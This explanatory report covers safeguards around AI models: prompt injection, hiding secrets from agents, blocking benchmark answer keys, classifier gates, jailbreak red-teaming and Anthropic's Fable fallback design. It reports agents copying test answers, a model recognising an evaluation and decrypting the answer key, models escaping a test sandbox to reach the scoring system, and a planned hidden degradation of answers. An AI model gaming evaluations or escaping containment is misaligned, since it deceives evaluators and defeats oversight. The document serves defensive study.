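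Lockdown Mode mainly limits what data can get out. A prompt injection can still reach the model in a cached page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. The limits on outgoing data are also incomplete. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it doesn't automatically disable connected apps in workspaces that an administrator manages. Users of personal accounts can also switch it off for a single chat. It therefore suits someone worried about data theft more than someone who needs an accurate summary of an untrustworthy page.

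### Hiding files and passwords

Developers often give a coding agent a list of files to leave alone. How well this works depends on what enforces the list. If only the agent's file-reading tool checks it, the agent may still be able to open a listed file with an ordinary command. It is much stronger to have the operating system block every program the agent runs from opening the file. Leaving the file out of the agent's workspace is stronger still, provided no copy remains.

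Copies of a file often remain after someone deletes it. Software projects usually keep a history of every earlier version, so a password file deleted last year may still be there. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists places where agents can find the answers to a coding test without going online, including version histories that contain the finished repair, solution text in configuration files and leftovers from earlier work. In one study it cites, agents scored lower when testers restricted their access to later versions of the code, which suggests that some of the earlier scores came from copying.

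Telling the model not to look does not count as a control in their scheme, because the test would then rely on the tested model's obedience. Isolating the test from the internet does count, but it can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings for the test. It first reported that the break-in reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the models were aiming at the scoring system.

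Passwords need different handling because the agent has to get past the login page without seeing them. In Chrome, the agent asks the user before signing in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Alternatively, the agent can pause while the user types the password, and the software sends the model no images of the screen until the user hands back control.

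Withholding the image isn't enough if the model can also read the page's underlying text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents could read passwords that the page displayed only as dots. Hiding a password also doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in, so a hijacked agent can still send money from the open account.

### Blocking answer keys

The best measurements of source exclusion come from models with web search. When such a model takes a public test, it may find a page that contains both the question and the answer. Blocking the sites that hold the answers should prevent this.

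Han and colleagues tested blocking by source with three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. Third parties had re-uploaded some of these copies, although the test's makers had put it behind an access form. After the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions in their three tests fell by about 15%.

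The overall scores fell much less. The strongest of the three agents scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with web access as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of this gain. Some of the rest must have come from legitimate research, and some may have come from answers copied from papers, blogs and other sites. Restricting the search to pages older than the test also lowered the scores, which suggests that pages published later had helped. But this result is hard to interpret, because the restriction excludes new research as well as new copies of the answers.

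The rule for spotting copies flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle", the test's initials, so it would have counted a dataset with "athletes" in its address as a leak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how inaccurate address rules can be. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests and flagged searches that returned addresses from dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites or pages naming the test. A language model then judged whether the pages the agent opened revealed the answer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

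| Test | Questions | Address rule flagged a search result | An opened page gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |

On MedXpertQA, the rule flagged results for 994 questions, but the agent found the answer for only 23 of them. A gate that blocked all those addresses would have withheld many harmless pages and missed any copy on a site outside its patterns. Leaks matter a great deal when they occur. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time when it came across the answer and 79% of the time one step later.

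An allowlist can also fail. Valyu's agent appears to search restricted or curated sources, such as the medical research index PubMed. It opened no page with the answer for any of 100 MedQA questions, but it had a leakage rate of 78% on a different test whose questions were drawn from PubMed articles. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and the answer for 60 of the same 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so these leaks can hardly have raised its score, but the 99% is also poor evidence that it can do research.

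Ordinary search results can also contain the answers to test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found the text of the correct answer in the results for 25.3% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because a short answer such as a country's name can appear by chance. The share fell to 13.8% when the results also had to contain a large part of the question's wording.

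Blocking known leaks may make little difference to a strong model's score. Anthropic found 11 tainted answers when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It reran those questions with an extended blocklist, and the model still got eight right. The total score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A blocklist of addresses is hard to keep complete. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* reports that Anthropic found such lists insufficient, and points out that some websites turn search queries into lasting pages, so agents taking a test can leave traces for later agents. According to PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's account, most of the leaked answers came from ordinary public material such as papers and blog posts. Blocking search results that name the test could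 catch some of these, because a test's name is nearly an exact string and the rule also works on sites nobody has listed.

### Working out what is missing

A gate can remove every copy of a fact and still leave enough for a model to work it out. If a budget shows a total of £500,000 and three of the four departments spend £420,000 between them, a model can work out that the fourth spends £80,000 even if that figure is deleted. Similarly, a memo with the word "Ember" removed may still mention the Leeds team, a launch in March and a battery supplier.

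Models can also infer facts about their own situation. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model recognised that it was being evaluated, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* adds that when the first copy of the answers was unusable, the model found another elsewhere. This was rare, happening in two runs on a test of 1,266 questions, but it took only reasoning, searching and programming, all of which newer models do better.

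Wang, Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases in which their agent found a question's wording or source but not its answer. On MedMCQA, the agent got 62% of these questions right, compared with 84% of those where the address rule had flagged a result but the agent had found neither the wording nor the answer. This suggests that a model can't always work out an answer from the text around it, though it doesn't show that the extra text did harm, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

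Sometimes the model doesn't need the surroundings because it learned the fact in training, and blocking sources can't remove that knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared nine models' answers without web access. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the models answered between 11% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory, but fewer than 2% of questions about recent events.

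A team can check for both problems by prompting a strong model for the removed fact, several times without any documents and several times with the edited ones. If the model answers correctly without documents, it can already recall or guess the fact, and withholding the documents achieves little. If it fails without documents but succeeds with the edited ones, the remaining text reveals the fact and the team has to remove more.

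## Building a classifier gate and setting its threshold

A question about how nerve agents harm the body and a question about how to make one may share most of their words, so a keyword list blocks both or neither. A classifier can learn the difference from examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a gate to stop its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the model's answer as it was generated. The models are old now, but Anthropic still follows much the same order of steps when it builds classifiers.

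### Writing the rules

The team began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should flag and what they should let through. Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Under the published rules on chemical weapons, the classifiers should flag conversations about acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, or about evading the controls on their sale.

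The list of content to let through is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and unrelated tasks, such as planning a workout. It also covers crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Those are for other safeguards to handle, and a classifier trained without examples of them labelled as allowed might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

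Adding training examples from this second list, which covers things to allow, improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. The team holds the false-alarm rate fixed when it compares classifiers, so a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry can only stay within the limit by flagging less of everything, including attacks.

### Generating examples and training

Real requests for chemical weapons are rare, so the team used language models to write the training examples:

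1. A model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse wrote requests for every category on both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would mislead the classifier.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
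4. It added a pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors, and used no customer conversations for this pool.
5. It trained a language model on the result.

The team got the best results by starting from a model trained only to predict text. Versions already trained as assistants did worse, probably because they had already learned a standard for what counts as harmful. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule.

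The input classifier reads the whole input and classifies it once. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the full answer will be harmful, so the software can stop the answer partway through. But in a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, 117 already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

More training data, larger classifiers and more kinds of rewriting all improved the results, but more attack examples did not always help. For a prototype, the team had a model invent new jailbreaks and harmless counterparts. The team left this material out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the boundary the classifier was meant to learn less clear.

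### Choosing a threshold

A trained classifier gives each input a score, and the gate flags inputs that score above a threshold. If a request scores 0.7, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 will flag it and one with a threshold of 0.8 will let it through. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits:

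- at most 0.5 percentage points more false alarms than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% false alarms on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points more on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse

This method avoids having to put a price on a chemical attack. Where an operator can estimate the losses, the expected-loss rule from earlier gives a threshold directly. Let q be the probability that a particular input is harmful, given its score. Flagging it is the cheaper choice when

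$$q > \frac{C}{C + aL}$$

where C is again the cost of withholding a harmless input, a the chance that the model mishandles a harmful one and L the loss when it does. In the invented mail example, with C at $1, a at 5% and L at $10,000, the gate should flag any email with more than about a 0.2% chance of being malicious.

Raw scores tend to overstate the danger because training sets contain a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. An input that scores 0.002 may therefore have less than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. The operator has to check on real traffic how often inputs with a given score turn out to be harmful.

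### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its gate catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are right. In the notation used earlier, with p for the share of harmful inputs, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

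$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| The gate catches every harmful request | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| False alarms fall by half, to 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16.0% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
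| 1,000 of the requests are harmful | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Halving the false alarms nearly doubles the share of correct flags, while catching the last five harmful requests barely changes it. Those five may still matter more, because one of them could lead to a death. A gate can also be worth using when few of its flags are correct, and the mail operator above should accept flags that are correct far less than 8.7% of the time. But a single flag is poor evidence against a user, because more than nine in ten of the people flagged here did nothing wrong.

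The false-alarm rate also depends on who is asking. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers hardly affected ordinary traffic but flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. A company that makes solvents would have to test the threshold on its own staff's questions.

### Testing on attacks and ordinary traffic

The team tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means recruiting people to attack a system and report its weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They had two months to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that works on nearly all questions in a subject. It focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with many steps of making a weapon and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

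To score the attempts, the team had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist. An attacker's answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions. When the team required the full level of detail, the best report had answers that counted for five. These figures may overstate the attackers' success, because some answers earned points just for being long.

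One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so the error is a good reason to test the whole product and not just the classifier.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so its success is weak evidence that a gate people would tolerate could work. The team therefore built a second version, aimed only at chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more rules for harmless content and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the new version, or about 19 more refused conversations. Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant, but if it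 was real, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

The second version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all the text the classifiers processed was input.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used classifiers to guard against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying it out, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Still, the result suggests that a gate of this kind delays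 determined attackers but can't be the only defence.

In a smaller comparison, most of the drop in successful attacks came from adding the input classifier. On a sample of the prototype testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### Judging the input and output together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the two-classifier design further and found that a classifier can miss harm when it sees only the input. Some inputs split a request into parts that each looked harmless, and the request became clear only when the model began to put them together. Some answers also looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. For example, "yes, two litres should be enough" could be about paint or poison if the question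 isn't shown.

These methods made the model perform worse. In tests on Claude Opus 4, two of these methods lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, respectively. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input that led to it. It first assesses the input alone, so it can still flag an openly harmful request before the model starts to answer. It then reassesses the exchange every few tokens as the answer grows. The old input classifier could do this without special training.

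Testers found high-risk jailbreaks less than half as often against the exchange classifier as against the old design. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours, compared with four against the old design, which took an average of 27 hours each. But the classifiers now cost 50% more to run, because a larger model was reading the outputs.

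### A cheap first stage and a costlier second

Most requests are obviously harmless and don't need a check that uses a lot of compute. Anthropic therefore put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front. It screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small one takes about 0.33 and the main one, now run on only a tenth of the traffic, takes 0.1. The total is 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it.

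Because the first stage only passes requests on to the second, its false alarms don't annoy users, and it can raise many more of them than a gate that blocks. It also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose it passes on 55,000 of the 1,000,000 requests above, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. About one in 560 of the requests reaching the second stage is then harmful, compared with one in 10,000 before. Classifying them is still difficult, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the most suspicious-looking ones.

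To cut the cost of the first stage, Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of harm:

$$P_t(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here h_t stands for the activations at token t, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

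Two refinements made the probe much more accurate. First, because a single odd token can produce a high score, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment. Second, the team gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so weighting every token equally would have taught the probe to give harmless openings high scores.

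In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The gate then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. In deployment, the gate refused 0.05% of requests, so about 99% of those passed to the classifier were allowed.

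The table gives the results for all four designs, with the cost of the classifiers relative to the old design.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Refusals in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
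| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The same post claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, and Anthropic's newer version of that old design refused only 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third, and the final system refuses more than the two designs just before it.

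The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds. Testers found no universal jailbreak against the final system. They had found none against the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with much effort and automated tools.

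A probe acts only after the main model has read the input, which is too late to protect a password or an answer key. Those need a separate classifier or a source rule in front of the model. The delay hardly matters for a question about weapons, because the harm lies in the answer, which the gate can still block. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

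### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used classifiers far more broadly in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building leading AI models, and attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests go to a fallback model.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories and has published examples of each.

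| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
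| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

The scheme has problems that setting a threshold doesn't solve. A security firm hired to break into a bank's network and a thief may send identical requests, and a classifier that reads only the text can't verify who is asking or with whose permission. Another rule blocks the search for flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find, so the same request can become allowed when a competitor releases a better model.

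The blocked requests in the two lower categories fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. This catches more of the harmful requests that a slightly higher threshold would miss. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. An attacker who gets a request just past the threshold can get only fairly harmless work from the model, and would have to get further past the classifiers before it would write ransomware.

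Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that 5.4% of automated attacks before the launch succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. These attacks could run for 400 turns and backtrack whenever the gate blocked them. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks.

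Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session looks worse than a rate per request. If a session has 50 requests and the gate flags 0.1% of them at random, about 5% of sessions will contain at least one flag. A safety margin also makes false-alarm rates harder to compare, because a developer can count a blocked scan of a public website as either a mistake or an intended effect of the margin.

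### Retraining after a bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

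Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

The 99% applies to one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block another. The retraining may also have kept little from attackers. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could do both. The retraining probably did more to restore access to Fable 5 than to prevent attacks, and it led to false alarms on programmers' requests.

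Since every retraining can have such drawbacks, a developer needs a way to decide which bypasses justify one. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Judging by Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored at or near 0.

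Developers also retrain classifiers to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules with expert advice, generated new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

A developer can loosen the rules on what a model may do while widening the classifier's safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, which probably includes some of what the June classifier blocked. Anthropic widened the safety margin at the same time because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The updated safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)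 reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

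## What to do with a flagged input

A gate's threshold determines which inputs it flags. What to do with a flagged input depends on why it is a problem and whether a person is there to respond.

| Outcome | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No available model should answer | A false alarm costs the user the whole answer |
| Pause so that the user can edit | The user wrote the flagged text | An attacker gets another try |
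| Replace the text with a notice | One item in a large batch is hostile | The task may need something else in that item |
| Ask a person | A mistake would be expensive and there is time to check | Most of what the reviewer sees is harmless |
| Send the request to a weaker model | The danger comes from the stronger model's abilities | The weaker model reads the flagged text |

Refusing is the simplest option, and it is right for a request for help making a nerve agent, because no version of the answer is acceptable. It is a poor response when the flag may well be wrong. In the earlier example of a gate that flagged 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, refusing would block more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

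Pausing works when the user can see the problem. Someone who pasted a long log file can delete the part unrelated to the question. But if the flagged line is in a web page that an agent opened, the user has nothing to edit.

Human review is expensive on a large service. If a gate flags 0.05% of requests, reviewers have to check 500 per million, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. A company could afford this for an agent that pays invoices, but not for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Reviewers who approve one harmless request after another may also stop reading carefully.

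The main argument for falling back to a weaker model is that it can still answer most of the harmless requests that a gate flags by mistake. Anthropic made this case when it launched Claude Fable 5, describing an answer from its Opus model as a far better experience than a refusal. Fallback makes sense when the risk is that the model will help someone do harm, since it limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do. It doesn't protect a password, which the weaker model could leak just as easily, and it can make prompt injection worse.

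### How Claude Fable handles a flagged request

Anthropic's Fable models are the most fully documented case of fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link the model to services such as email. If a user asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a folder of laboratory reports, a paragraph on virology in one of them could therefore trigger a fallback, even if the user typed nothing about viruses. Shortly after the June launch, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even tasks like reading a blog post.

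The outcome depends on the category. This is how the rules stand in December 2026:

| Category | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Much dual-use work in virology, toxicology and drug design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Development of leading AI models | Infrastructure for training across many machines, design of AI chips | Claude Opus 5 answers |
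| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Asking the model to reproduce its private reasoning | Nobody answers |

At launch, Opus 4.8 handled all the fallbacks, including those for suspected distillation. Anthropic now blocks outright any attempt to extract Fable's reasoning. An honest user probably loses little, because another model couldn't report it anyway.

Each category of flagged Fable request goes to the newest Opus model that won't hand it off again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 itself falls back to Opus 4.8 on requests such as writing exploits, so sending Fable's cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 would often lead to a second handoff. Opus 5 has no such fallback for biology or AI development. The newer Opus 5.5 does, because it is more capable in biology, and it hands those requests to Opus 5.

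Falling back to a weaker model withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, measured by 16 milestones. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5) reached 10.75 milestones on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. An attacker who triggers the fallback loses about half of the progress but still gets a capable model. How much of that ability the attacker can use then depends on Opus's own safeguards.

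Anthropic's apps rerun the blocked request on Opus in the same conversation. They notify the user that the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may immediately trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and the classifiers review it again. Editing the earlier message often helps avoid this.

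Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry on Fable or send it unchanged to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than get an answer from Opus. If Opus blocks the request too, editing is the only immediate option.

### Whether Fable reads the request first

News reports at launch left it unclear whether Fable processes a request before the gate acts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes prompts passing through classifiers that can send them to Opus 4.8, which suggests that the check comes before the model. But SC Media reported that the first stage screens the model's internal activations.

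The system card confirms SC Media's version for cybersecurity. Fable 5 uses the two-stage design described earlier, an activation probe followed by a separate classifier, so Fable has already processed the request before either stage can act. This fits the launch post, which refers to classifiers that prevent the main model "from responding". For biology, Anthropic describes classifiers that look for harmful outputs as well as harmful requests, so part of that check must happen after Fable has begun to answer.

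Some blocks come only after the model has started work. Anthropic's help page covers blocks midway through an answer, and the delay can be greater in long agent tasks. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, but only after 27 turns on average. By then the model had read the task and taken many steps towards completing it. That may be acceptable if the early steps are harmless groundwork, but we can't tell from the average how far the model had got.

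Strictly speaking, the first flagged request is monitored, not withheld. Withholding begins with the next message, because the conversation has moved to Opus and Fable reads nothing further unless the user switches back.

### What developers receive

Companies that build products on Claude send requests to the model through an interface called the API, where fallback is off unless the developer configures it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request produces a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the request is blocked before the model produces any output, the response is empty. A program that checks only for error messages could miss the refusal, treat the response as an ordinary blank answer, and carry on.

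A refusal usually comes with a category, such as cybersecurity, biology, AI development, reasoning extraction or other areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The category helps the developer decide how to respond. For instance, a refusal for reasoning extraction often results from the developer's own instructions, such as a form with a field for the model's private notes. The user can't see or edit those instructions, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the form.

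A developer who wants refused requests to fall back to another model can either let Anthropic choose the model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. The response contains a marker that records which model declined, which one took over and why. If the weaker fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a busy service has to reserve enough capacity on that model as well.

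A block midway through an answer is harder to handle. If the product shows text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. If the product waits for the full answer, the API leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts again. In the first case, only ordinary text carries over. If Fable has already written a tool call to send an email when the block comes, the fallback model doesn't see that call and may write it again. A program that runs tool calls as soon as they appear could then send the email twice.

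After a conversation falls back, the API also sends later requests directly to the weaker model for about an hour, which saves paying for attempts that Fable would probably decline again. These later answers contain no handoff marker, because no model declined the request on that turn. A product that notifies users only when it finds a marker would mention the switch once, then continue on Opus without telling them. The developer can avoid this by checking the name of the answering model in every response.

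### The dispute over invisible safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to hide from users a safeguard for requests to help develop leading AI models. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers less useful rather than pass the requests to another model. It would do this by methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or retraining a small part of its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

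Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers building equally risky systems, possibly without comparable safeguards. It acknowledged it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when triggered, but treats the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

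A deliberately weakened answer can do more harm than a refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or use another model, but one who gets a subtly poor design may build it and never find out why it failed. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had less evidence for correcting its mistakes. Researchers comparing models might have mistaken the weakened answers for Fable's real ability.

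Others objected to the restriction itself. The Batch compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications, and argued that it raises concerns even when users know about it. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifiers enforced an existing rule. But this doesn't answer the complaint that the restriction protects Anthropic from competition.

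Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

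The explanation contains a serious argument for hidden safeguards. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt has failed and can keep trying until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier needs a safety margin, so it has to flag more harmless requests. Attackers learn less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner. However, the attackers in this case would be skilled AI developers, who might well notice that the answers were poor.

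By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates, which suggests that the visible version did not need to cause many false alarms. Three months of refinement may explain this, so a hidden safeguard could still have been quicker to get ready. But the drawback of making this safeguard visible seems to have been largely temporary.

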